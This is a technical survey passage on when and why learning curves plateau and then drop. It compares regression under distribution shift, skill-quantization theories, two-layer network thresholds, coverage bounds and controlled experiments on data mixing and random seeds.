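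In the plateau example with a noise variance of 1, learning the first 100 directions from n source samples adds (1² + 2² + … + 100²)/n, or 338,350/n, times the plateau height. Directions 51 to 100 make up 87% of that sum. Doubling the source variance along those 50 directions would therefore cut the data requirement by 44%, while doubling it along the first 50 would cut it by 6%. If the source spectrum had a = 1.5 instead of 2 and the target stayed the same, the simple formula d0^(a+1) would give a threshold of 100,000 samples instead of a million.

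The training distribution that works best at one sample size may not be best at another. Canatar and colleagues optimised the sampling of handwritten 8s and 9s for a training set of 30 images. The optimised distribution beat uniform sampling at that size but could do worse with larger training sets.

Adding target data can help a great deal or hardly at all. In the plateau example, the source varies at least as much as the target in every direction, so with equal noise a source example is at least as informative about every weight as a target example. By the rule above, matching a million source examples takes about three million target examples. Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss similar cases as "positive distribution shift".

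If the target inputs are 100 times larger and the noise is unchanged, about 300 target examples are enough. The source threshold does not change, so it does not indicate how useful target data would be.

Wu and colleagues (2022) study linear regression with pretraining on source data followed by finetuning on target data. They prove that a number of source samples proportional to N² is enough to match training on N target samples, provided the noise is not too small and the target's main directions are also strong in the source. They also construct a problem where neither dataset works well alone. In this problem, the target's most important direction has variance 1 in the target data but only ε² in the source data, where ε is the desired target error. The target also has about 2/√ε lesser directions, whose noise slows training from scratch.

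With ε = 0.0001, and leaving out constants, the problem needs at least 100 million samples if all of them come from the source and at least a million if all come from the target. Pretraining followed by finetuning needs about 10,000 of each, ignoring logarithmic factors. Pretraining learns a second weight that is easy to learn from the source, and finetuning then uses a small step size, which corrects the important weight without adding much noise to the others. The logarithmic factors multiply the two figures by about 9 and 85, which brings the total to roughly 940,000. At this accuracy, the combination needs about a hundred times fewer samples than source data alone, but almost as many as target data alone. The saving over target data becomes large only for much smaller errors.

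Their simulations made the source and target distributions less aligned by reversing the order of the source variances along the first 5, 10 or 20 of 200 directions. With 5 reversed, training on source data matched training on target data. With 10 reversed, training on source data did clearly worse, but a small amount of finetuning closed the gap. With 20 reversed, the target's strongest direction had a source variance of only 1/400, and a model pretrained on 5,000 source samples needed nearly as much target data as a model trained from scratch.

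Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, ask when such a two-step procedure improves the slope of the error curve, as opposed to its height. Their finetuning step penalises movement away from the pretrained weights. Both spectra are plain power laws, so no plateau arises. In one of their settings the source variance falls as i^(−2) and the target variance as i^(−6). If a target dataset of size n comes with a source dataset of size n^0.75, their formulas give these slopes:

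- source data alone: −0.75
- target data alone: −0.88
- both: −0.94

When the target dataset has a million samples, the source dataset here has only about 32,000. It still helps because it has far more variance along the late directions. If the source dataset is at least as large as the target dataset, adding the target data no longer improves the slope.

The paper also reports results for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, trained on educational web text and then on Python code. When the amount of web text grew along with the amount of code, the loss on code fell faster over part of the range than with either dataset alone. The advantage shrank when the model made several passes over the code. These loss measurements cover a limited range of sizes and don't test for a threshold.

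### Why momentum does not help

An optimiser with momentum adds part of the previous change in the weights to each new one, which lets a model learn more directions in the same number of steps. In the plateau example, momentum can lower the threshold by at most logarithmic factors, because plain SGD is already as good as any method up to those factors.

Momentum helps when the true weights may be much larger in later directions. Liu and colleagues show that plain SGD stays optimal, up to logarithms, as long as the largest squared weight allowed at direction i grows no faster than i. Beyond that point, the ideal step size would have to grow with n, which would make training unstable. For a = 2, adding momentum keeps SGD optimal until the largest allowed squared weight grows as i^(5/3). The plateau example caps every squared weight at 1, so it is well within the range where plain SGD is enough.

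### When the correct answers differ

All these results assume that the source and the target share the same true weights. Under concept shift the weights differ, so more source data can raise the target error.

Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, give an exact condition for ridge regression when the inputs have the same distribution in training and testing and vary equally in every direction. Let w be the source weights and u the target weights. With no data the model predicts zero, and its error is the squared length of u. With unlimited data it learns w exactly, and its error is the squared length of w − u. The second error is smaller only if

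(w · u) / (w · w) > 1/2.

If the ridge penalty is the best one for the source, the error either only falls or only rises between these two extremes. At every sample size, more data therefore helps if the ratio is above 1/2 and hurts if it is below. If w and u have equal length, the ratio is 1/2 when the angle between them is 60 degrees. If some features keep their weights on the target and the others' weights drop to zero, more data helps only when the features that keep their weights carry more than half of the squared weight. The amount of noise doesn't affect the condition.

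When directions have different variances, the error can rise and fall at different stages. In the even problem, if a target weight is the negative of the source weight, a model that has learned the source weight makes four times the squared error of a model that left it at zero. The table repeats the earlier calculation with some target weights reversed, again giving target error as a fraction of the original plateau.

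| Samples | Same weights | Directions 1–10 reversed | Directions 51–100 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 2.03 |

With the early directions reversed, the target error rises by a third before it starts to fall, and it cannot fall below 0.4. With the late directions reversed, the target error follows the ordinary curve up to 100,000 samples, then rises to twice that of an untrained model. No measurement on the source or the target up to that point would detect the reversal.

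Nguyen and colleagues found both patterns in their exact formulas for a model with two levels of variance. A strong concept shift in the high-variance features gave a peak at intermediate sample sizes, while one in the low-variance features gave a minimum followed by a rise. They also trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. When the weights for the test question differed enough from those for the examples, longer prompts made the answers worse, in close agreement with the regression theory.

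## Theories in which skills are learned one at a time

In the regression example, target error stays flat because the target depends on directions that vary little in the source. Other theories explain a plateau by the number of examples of each skill. In these theories, a model must learn many separate skills, some of them rare, and it learns each one all at once. Average error falls smoothly because it combines many small drops at different sample sizes, while error on a task that needs one rare skill has a single large drop.

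### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that prediction depends on a long list of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it acquires the skill after seeing a fixed number of relevant examples, τ. If a fraction p_k of the training examples exercise skill k, then D examples contain about D × p_k of them, and the network learns the skill at

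D ≈ τ/p_k.

A skill that is ten times rarer therefore needs ten times the data.

To get a smooth curve for the average, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies follow a power law, with p_k proportional to k^(−(α+1)) for some positive α. The last skill learned from D examples is the n for which D × p_n = τ, so n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). If every missing skill costs the same on the examples that need it, the remaining error is proportional to the sum of p_k over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). Putting the two together,

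average error above its floor ∝ D^(−α/(α+1)).

If α = 1, τ = 1,000, and a missing skill causes an error of 1 on each example that requires it, then p_k = 0.608/k², and the average error should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data.

| Samples | Skills learned | Average error | Error on a task that needs only skill 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,645 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 164,500 | 10 | 0.058 | 1 |
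| 4.1 million | 50 | 0.012 | 1 |
| 16.4 million | 100 | 0.0060 | 0 |
| 1.6 billion | 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0 |

When the network learns skill 100, the average error drops by only 1% of its value, which would be hard to see on any plot. On a test set of only examples that need skill 100, the error drops from 1 to 0. Switching to that test set is a covariate shift.

The step is sharp only if τ is large, because the number of relevant examples in a random training set varies. With τ = 1,000, the chance of having enough rises from 10% to 90% as the training set grows by about 8%. If a single example were enough, as in an earlier model by Marcus Hutter that Michaud and colleagues build on, the same rise would take a 22-fold increase in data. Any one run would still show a step, but the average over many runs would rise gradually.

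A task can also draw on several skills. Its error still falls abruptly if the skills occur with similar frequency, but falls gradually if their frequencies vary widely. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often the training text exercises it.

The theory also links the exponent for data to the exponent for model size. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the average error falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, so the exponent for data should be smaller than the exponent for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.076 in 2020, which implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they found 0.095.

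### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. One part of the string identifies a subtask, and the network has to report whether three particular positions in the rest of the string contain an odd or even number of ones. The positions differ between subtasks, so learning one doesn't help with another. They used 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law (α = 0.4), and training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

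Small networks with one hidden layer learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The error on each stayed flat and then dropped, and the average error followed a power law. The number of subtasks learned grew with data about as predicted, but the exponents for the average error did not match well. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time than their rarity implied. For data, the exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to stopping each run when its average test error was lowest, which was sometimes before the network had learned its last subtasks. All the runs in the data experiment used the same seed, so they don't show how much the thresholds vary by chance.

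The quantization model assumes that skills arrive in steps. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the steps from a simple model of training on the same problem. Their model already contains a function that solves each subtask, and multiplies it by two adjustable numbers, a and b. It has learned the subtask when the product a × b reaches the right size. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. When both start near zero, neither changes much at first, but each increase speeds up the other. The strength of skill k, as a fraction of its final value, is

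strength = 1/(1 + (1/r − 1) × exp(−c × p_k × T)),

where r is the starting strength, T the training time and c a constant that depends on the step size. This is an S-shaped curve whose midpoint comes at a time proportional to 1/p_k.

A model given ready-made solutions could learn a subtask from one example. A real network has to learn which positions matter, so Nam and colleagues split each ready-made solution into 800 pieces that the model has to combine. After full training on d examples of the subtask, the strength is 1 − √(1 − d/800), which reaches 1 at 800 examples. They chose 800 to fit a network trained on a single subtask, then used it to predict the learning curves of a network trained on five subtasks with α = 0.6. For those frequencies, the thresholds 800/p_k run from about 1,350 examples for the most common subtask to 17,700 for the rarest. The predictions were close to the average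 of at least ten runs.

The real curves rose more steeply than the formula predicts. Under the formula, a subtask reaches 5% of its full strength after 80 examples and 29% after 400. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare subtask as noise in the more common ones. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and found that five subtasks emerged at times that grew as k^(α+1), as predicted. That experiment varied training time, not the amount of data.

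### A sharp transition for each hidden direction

Nam and colleagues give their model the solutions and keep the skills separate by design. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that similar steps occur in a network that has to find the solutions itself, with nothing to keep the skills apart. The correct answer to an input x is a sum of P terms,

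answer = a_1 × σ(v_1 · x) + a_2 × σ(v_2 · x) + … + a_P × σ(v_P · x).

Each v_p is a hidden direction, orthogonal to the others, and a_p is its strength. The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors that vary equally in every direction, so the hidden directions differ only in how much they affect the answer.

The function σ is the same for every term, and its shape makes the problem hard. One example is σ(z) proportional to z⁴ − 6z² + 3. For Gaussian inputs, this function is uncorrelated with every straight line and parabola, and a polynomial needs degree at least four to help predict it. Ren and colleagues call this minimum degree the information exponent and require it to be above two.

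The learner is a two-layer network with m neurons, trained by SGD with a fresh example at every step. Each neuron starts out pointing in a random direction. Let u be the squared cosine of the angle between a neuron and the hidden direction it will eventually find. In 1,000 dimensions, a random start gives u of about 0.001. With a fourth-degree σ, the correlation between the neuron's output and the hidden term is proportional to u², or about a millionth, so the neuron has almost nothing to follow. While u is small, it grows according to

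du/dt ≈ 8 × a × u²,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The solution is

u(t) = 1/(1/u(0) − 8 × a × t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(8 × a × u(0)). For a = 1 and u(0) = 0.001, that is t = 125. After half of that time, u has only doubled to 0.002. It reaches 0.01 after 90% of the time and 0.1 after 99%. The formula stops being accurate as u approaches 1, but by then the neuron needs very little more time to line up with the hidden direction. Its output stays tiny until it has lined up, so the error is nearly constant until close to the end and then drops by an amount proportional to a².

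The main theorem extends this to many directions at once. Each hidden direction p has a transition time T_p, which is inversely proportional to a_p. The network has learned almost nothing about direction p slightly before T_p, and has learned it almost exactly slightly after. The time between these two points, as a fraction of T_p, shrinks toward zero as d grows.

The proof is difficult because neurons could interfere with one another, for example by learning the same direction. Ren and colleagues show that neurons hardly interact while they are small. Once a neuron has learned a direction, the network's output accounts for the corresponding term, so that direction no longer attracts other neurons.

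If the strengths follow a power law, a_p = p^(−β) with β above 1/2, the error left after the first p directions is the sum of the remaining squared strengths, which is proportional to p^(1−2β). To relate this to sample size, the step size has to suit the weakest direction that the run is meant to learn. A weaker direction then needs more steps and also smaller ones, so its threshold grows as 1/a_p²:

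threshold for direction p ≈ d^(k−1) × (a polynomial in P)/a_p²,

where k is the information exponent. The total error falls as n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)) until the network runs out of neurons. With β = 1, direction 10 needs 100 times as many samples as direction 1, and the total error falls as the square root of the data, exactly as in the quantization example. The two theories always give the same exponent when the squared strengths decline at the same rate as the skill frequencies, so a measured exponent cannot tell them apart.

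Because the polynomial is unspecified, the formula predicts the ratios between thresholds but not their values. The theorem also requires far more input dimensions than hidden directions. The simulation used 2,048 dimensions and 1,024 directions. Its slope of error against computation was slightly steeper than the predicted −1/3. The simulation used exact averages over the input distribution instead of samples, so it tested the steps in training time but not the threshold in sample size.

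The training and test distributions are the same here. To get a plateau on a separate target, one has to imagine a task that depends on a single term of the sum.

### Why regression gives a kink and these networks give steps

In linear regression, SGD removes the same fraction of a weight's remaining error at every step, so the weight improves fastest at the start and slows down afterwards. In the model of Nam and colleagues and the network of Ren and colleagues, the rate of improvement grows with what the network has already learned, so a network that starts near zero improves very slowly for a long time and then quickly.

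With a fixed step size, SGD takes 22 times as many steps to learn 90% of a regression weight as to learn 10%. In Nam and colleagues' formula, with a starting strength of 0.001, reaching 90% takes a little under twice as much training time as reaching 10%. For a single direction in Ren and colleagues' equations, with u(0) = 0.001, u takes only about 1.3% longer to reach 0.9 than to reach 0.1.

The regression plateau, by contrast, can end without a sudden change in any single weight. The bound from Liu and colleagues also holds for every method, whereas Ren and colleagues' transition times apply only to SGD on this network. Another algorithm might find the hidden directions from fewer samples.

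Nam and colleagues' threshold of 800 examples is an intermediate case. The S-shaped curve in training time comes from the product of two numbers, while the curve in sample size comes from a standard regression result about fitting 800 unknowns with fewer than 800 examples.

Some progress also goes unseen during a plateau of this kind. In Ren and colleagues' equations, u grows tenfold in the first 90% of the waiting time while the error barely changes. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments, where networks gradually learned "quiet" internal features before they suddenly mastered the whole task. Measurements inside a network might therefore show that a step is coming when the error does not.

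### Sparse features and the scaling exponents

Skills can also be rare in plain linear regression, if some inputs are usually zero. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) studies inputs whose j-th coordinate is nonzero with probability p_j = j^(−(α1+1)). The paper's illustration is the word "pheochromocytoma", which almost never appears but is very informative when it does. Only examples with a nonzero j-th coordinate carry information about the j-th weight, so the data contain none until D × p_j reaches about 1. This is the quantization model's threshold with τ = 1.

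For α1 above zero, the number of coordinates that D examples ever activate grows only as D^(1/(α1+1)). With α1 = 1, 10,000 examples activate about 177 coordinates. The coordinates that never appear dominate the error, which gives different exponents for data and for parameters:

- error limited by parameters ∝ N^(−(α1+α2+1))
- error limited by data ∝ D^(−(α1+α2+1)/(α1+1))

Here α2 controls how large a coordinate is when it is not zero. For α1 = 1 and α2 = 0.3, the exponents are 2.3 for parameters and 1.15 for data. If the inputs were Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, every coordinate would be active in every example and both exponents would be 2.3. The variances alone therefore don't determine how fast error falls with data, and a threshold calculated only from them, as in the earlier regression example, could be far too low when features are sparse.

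Sous and Winer confirmed these exponents in simulations of the linear model. They then passed the inputs through a fixed layer of random nonlinear units and trained only the output weights. The curves for dense inputs had an exponent of about 1.5, as did the curve for sparse inputs against model size. The curve for sparse inputs against data was shallower, with an exponent of about 1.2, but this gap was much smaller than in the linear theory. The answers contained no noise, and the network could not adapt its features, so the exponents may differ in ordinary training.

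### Evidence from single tokens in language models

Nobody knows which skills are needed to predict human text, so researchers look for steps in the loss on individual tokens. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes trained on the same text. The loss fell at a single model size on some tokens, but at several sizes on most. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once. They also concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since each size was trained only once.

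"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to measure the skill frequencies by grouping 10,000 predictions by which parameters training on each one would change. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08. This is weak support at best, because the paper estimates that the slope is uncertain by at least 0.2, and the same method gave about −1.1 on the parity problem, where the true slope was −1.4.

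Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, with more than 110 training runs on real text, models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. One set of 50 runs varied the amount of data from 1 to 35 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off. In the examples they show, the drop came at about the same time under different seeds. The times of these drops followed a power law. Adding up identical drops at those times closely reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve, whether loss was plotted against training steps, data or model size. Giving more weight to text whose tokens were about to become learnable made the loss fall 11% faster.

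This is the best evidence so far that a smooth loss curve in a real language model can be a sum of many localised drops. But Wang and colleagues fitted one S-shaped curve to each token, so even a token that improved in several stages would get a single learning time. Their results therefore don't show whether most tokens depend on one skill or many. A task also usually involves many tokens.

The shape of the total curve can't show whether skills are learned one at a time, because other mechanisms also produce power laws, as the random-walk experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* showed. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the data exponent from how fast correlations between tokens fade and how fast extra context reduces uncertainty, without referring to individual skills.

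The assumption that skills are learned independently is also doubtful. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes a "Domino" model in which skills are learned one after another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that skills emerge in a similar order across model families. This could be because models learn more frequent skills first, or because they may need some skills before they can learn others. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) adds that tasks can cross a chosen accuracy level in a fixed order even if each improves along a smooth power law, because their slopes, starting levels and floors differ. A consistent order is therefore not evidence that each skill is learned abruptly.

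### The coverage principle

In all the theories above, a falling average loss can hide a lack of progress on a particular task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that the loss can also understate progress. They consider a model that gets N attempts at each question, with a checker that picks out a correct answer if there is one. Such a model can succeed even if a correct answer is unlikely on any single attempt, as long as one is likely to turn up within N attempts.

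Let π(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the training data, and π̂(y|x) the probability that the trained model gives it. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability, over prompts and responses drawn from the data, that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

Despite its name, coverage (Cov_N) measures what the model fails to cover, so lower values are better. For example, Cov_100 = 0.02 means that 2% of responses drawn from the data are at least 100 times less likely under the model than in the data.

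Cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, depends on the same ratio. The amount by which it exceeds its minimum is the average of log(π/π̂), called the KL divergence. A few responses with very large ratios can dominate that average, but they add little to Cov_N, which counts them without regard to how large their ratios are. Suppose one of two possible responses has a true probability of 0.001 and the training set has 500 examples. The rare response has a 61% chance of never appearing, in which case the best-fitting model gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the response the model fails to cover occurs only 0.1% of the time.

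The main theorem applies to the model in a given class that makes the n training examples most probable. It assumes that the class includes the true distribution and that N is at least 8. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≤ (1/log N) × min over ε of [log M(ε)/n + ε] + [log M(c × log N) + log(1/δ)]/n.

M(ε) is the number of reference models needed so that every model in the class is within ε of one of them, measured by the log-probability of any response. It measures how rich the class is, and c is a fixed constant. The first term is a standard statistical error divided by log N, so it shrinks as more attempts are allowed. The second term accounts for responses too rare to learn from n examples. It measures the class only at a coarse resolution, which gets coarser as N grows. Chen and colleagues show that neither term can be removed in general.

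The bound does not explicitly depend on response length, but the KL divergence of a whole response can grow in proportion to its length. For one simple class, Chen and colleagues prove that any learned model from the class can have a KL divergence of at least length/(4n). In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to length, while the coverage profile did not. During part of one training run, coverage got worse while the KL divergence kept improving, so the loss can make coverage look either worse or better than it is.

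The theorem describes the best-fitting model, which ordinary training may not find. Chen and colleagues construct a problem in which coverage does get worse with length under plain SGD. Rescaling each update according to the size of its gradient removes that dependence. The results also assume that the training data contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability, an assumption that fails when a skill is rare.

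The two-response example has a threshold, although the theorem does not. To cover a response of probability p with failure probability at most δ, the model needs about log(1/δ)/p examples, or roughly 3,000 when p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. Performance on a target that depends entirely on that response can plateau even while Cov_N, averaged over the source, is small and falling.

### Comparing the thresholds

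The table compares these theories with the regression threshold. Most of the formulas are proved under their theory's assumptions, so an observation that contradicts a formula would show that the theory doesn't describe the observed network, not that the mathematics is wrong.

| Theory | What is scarce | Threshold in samples | Curve for the target | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
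| Regression under covariate shift | Source variance along the needed directions | s² × d0^(a+1) | Flat, then a power law | Four times the noise variance leaves the threshold unchanged |
| Quantization | Examples of the skill | τ/p_k | One step, if the task needs one skill | Doubling a skill's frequency does not halve its threshold |
| Solvable parity model | Examples of the subtask | 800/p_k in the networks tested | Slow rise that steepens up to the threshold | Rare subtasks need a very different number of their own examples |
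| Two-layer network | Effect of a hidden direction on the answer | Proportional to 1/a_p² | Long plateau, then a very steep drop | Doubling a direction's strength does not cut its threshold to a quarter |
| Sparse features | Examples in which the feature is not zero | About 1/p_j | A step in one run, gradual on average | Sparse and dense inputs with equal variances give the same data exponent |
| Coverage | Examples of rare responses | None overall; about log(1/δ)/p for one response | Upper bound falls smoothly | Coverage gets worse with response length even for the best-fitting model |

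Several of these theories predict that a rarer skill needs more data, so confirming this would not favour one over another. Repeating the training data is a more informative test, because it can show whether the limit is the number of distinct examples or the number of training steps. The quantization model gives the same exponent in both cases. If the limit is distinct examples, further passes over the same data will not end the plateau. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes this in its scaling law, on the grounds that repeated passes create no new rare skills. If more passes do end the plateau, the network already had enough examples and needed more training time, as in the slow early growth that Nam and colleagues and Ren and colleagues describe.

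## Controlled training experiments: rare data and random seeds

More passes over the same examples do not always end a plateau. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with short biographies of invented people. One model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Another model of the same size was trained for a sixteenth as long, on a mixture with twice the share of biographies. It was trained on each biography about 400 times and recalled 40% of the facts.

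In these experiments, researchers build the training data themselves and change one condition at a time so they can identify causes. The condition may be the amount of data, the mixing ratio, the model's size or the random seed. Most experiments keep the amount of data fixed or change it along with something else, so few test a threshold in sample size.

### Biographies mixed into web text

Each invented person has a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn at random, so nothing in the web text helps a model guess them. Every time a biography comes up in training, its five sentences appear in a new order with newly chosen wording. To test recall, Gu and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact match. Random guessing scores about 0.4%.

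They varied the mixing ratio and the model size, and usually trained for 32 billion tokens. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters recalled less than 0.5% of the facts at mixing ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and about 80% at 0.4. Nothing in between was tried, so these runs don't show the shape of the transition. The runs with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies used smaller steps and three seeds per ratio:

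| Mixing ratio | Mean recall | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 3.1 |

This curve has a kink at about 0.25 and then rises steadily. Gu and colleagues also saw the transition in validation loss, a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring did not create it.

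When training length is fixed, a higher ratio also means more exposures to each biography. To separate the two effects, Gu and colleagues extended training at a ratio of 0.2. The 70-million-parameter model reached 3,000 exposures per biography and the 410-million-parameter model reached about 200, but recall stayed near zero in both.

They also measured how long the smaller model takes to reach 40% recall. Above a ratio of about 0.4, training time is proportional to 1/ratio, so the number of exposures needed is constant, as the quantization model assumes. Below that, the time grows much faster as the ratio falls, and at 0.25 it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher ratios predicts.

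Changing the model size had a similar effect. At each ratio from 0.1 to 0.4, the smallest models recalled almost nothing, and recall rose above 60% once the model passed a critical size, which was smaller for higher ratios. The effect also appeared when Gu and colleagues mixed in examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers. A 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.5 reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples. There are 10^60 possible lists, so the model must have learned a procedure rather than memorised the answers.

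### Why more data may not end the plateau

Gu and colleagues explain the transition by competition for limited capacity, which they compare to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. Suppose a model can store M bits of information about its training data. If it uses them all for web text, the lowest web loss it can reach is C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. Each bit lowers that loss by less than the one before, and the last bit lowers it by α × A × M^(−(α+1)).

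A bit spent on the biographies lowers the loss on biography text by p, the probability that a given fact comes up at a random point in that text. The web text makes up 1 − r of the mixture and the biographies make up r. Storing biographies therefore lowers the total loss only if

r × p > (1 − r) × α × A × M^(−(α+1)).

When the inequality fails, the best model of that size stores no biographies, even if it has room for all of them. The 70-million-parameter model almost certainly had room. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, or 140 million bits for this model. The 320,000 biographies contain only about 15 million bits, judging by the number of possible values for each attribute.

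The condition does not depend on the number of training samples. Doubling the web text and the biographies together leaves both sides unchanged, so under this theory, adding data in the same proportions never ends the plateau. In the earlier regression example, enough data always ends the plateau because the model can learn any number of directions, but it would not if capacity were limited to fewer than d0 directions. An experimenter has to change the model or the mixture, as well as the amount of data, to tell the two cases apart.

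The theory assumes that training finds the best possible model, but real training may not. The run with 3,000 exposures is consistent with a permanent plateau but can't prove one, because a plateau ten times longer would have looked the same.

A more specific prediction is that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a single fact should be proportional to M^(−(α+1)), where M is model size. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies of unequal frequency at a mixing ratio of 0.01. The measured exponent was 1.15, against 1.28 predicted from the web loss. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 model families show a similar trend when Wikipedia page views are used as a proxy for frequency, but these models were not trained on controlled data.

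The theory fits the location of the threshold better than the shape of the curve above it. As r rises past the threshold, capacity in the best model shifts from web text to biographies, and the amount left for web text is proportional to ((1 − r)/r)^(1/(α+1)). Raising r from 0.25 to 0.28 frees about 11% of the capacity, enough for all 320,000 biographies. The real model recalled 7% of them at r = 0.30 and only 58% at r = 0.45, perhaps because 32 billion tokens were too few to reach the best allocation.

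### Making each fact more frequent

Because the condition depends on r × p, a developer can satisfy it by making each fact more frequent within the biography data instead of raising the mixing ratio. The simplest way is to discard some biographies, which Gu and colleagues did with the 410-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2. The recall figures appear to count all 1.28 million biographies, including the discarded ones, since the bottom row comes close to a ceiling of 25%.

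| Biographies kept | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

Increasing the number of biographies from 720,000 to 800,000 reduced the frequency of each one by only 10%, but recall fell from 40% to about 1%. With the full set, raising the mixing ratio to 0.3 left recall at 0.45% and made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

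Another remedy is to state the facts more briefly. For 275,000 real people with Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues wrote each person's name, birth date and occupation as a short formula and added these lines to the original text, keeping the overall ratio at 0.1. When the added lines equaled 10% of the original token count, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many.

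Both remedies improve recall without adding training tokens, and discarding biographies reduces the number of distinct examples. An account based only on sample size would not predict this improvement.

The critical mixing ratio also varies greatly between experiments. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, of which 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1% were comparisons such as which of two countries is larger. With 0.01% or less, the models ended up choosing a country by its position in the question. With 0.1% or more, their choices came to depend on the countries' real areas. Each result is an average over three seeds. Because the total was fixed, the number of comparisons rose with the ratio, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

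The share can be smaller still for isolated facts. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) adjusted the training data of a billion-parameter model during training, and estimates that each text had to make up about 0.003% of the data for the model to learn a fact reliably. The ratio at which Gu and colleagues' small model began to learn was much higher, at 0.3, because it had to cover 320,000 biographies. Each biography made up only about 0.0001% of the data, some 30 times less than 0.003%.

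### Two-peaked outcomes across seeds

Gu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat most of their runs with different seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used models small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the model's depth (its number of layers) and its width, with 200 seeds at each size. They kept the training distribution the same throughout.

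At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others failed almost completely, with few in between. The invented figures below show how this can make a gradual change look like a jump. In them, every successful run scores 90% and every failed run scores 0.

| Relative model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
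| 4 | 45% | 41% | 0% |
| 8 | 65% | 59% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The odds of success and the mean rise gradually, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 55% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come at any of the four steps, and a 43% chance of seeing some larger model do worse than a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues also found that the most common accuracy on addition jumped with size while the mean rose more smoothly.

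Some of the change was abrupt even across all the runs together. Successful runs first appeared in substantial numbers at three layers when depth varied, and at two attention heads per layer when width varied. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger, so a study with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

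A mean across runs can also hide progress. In a counting task, average accuracy fell with model width over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving with width.

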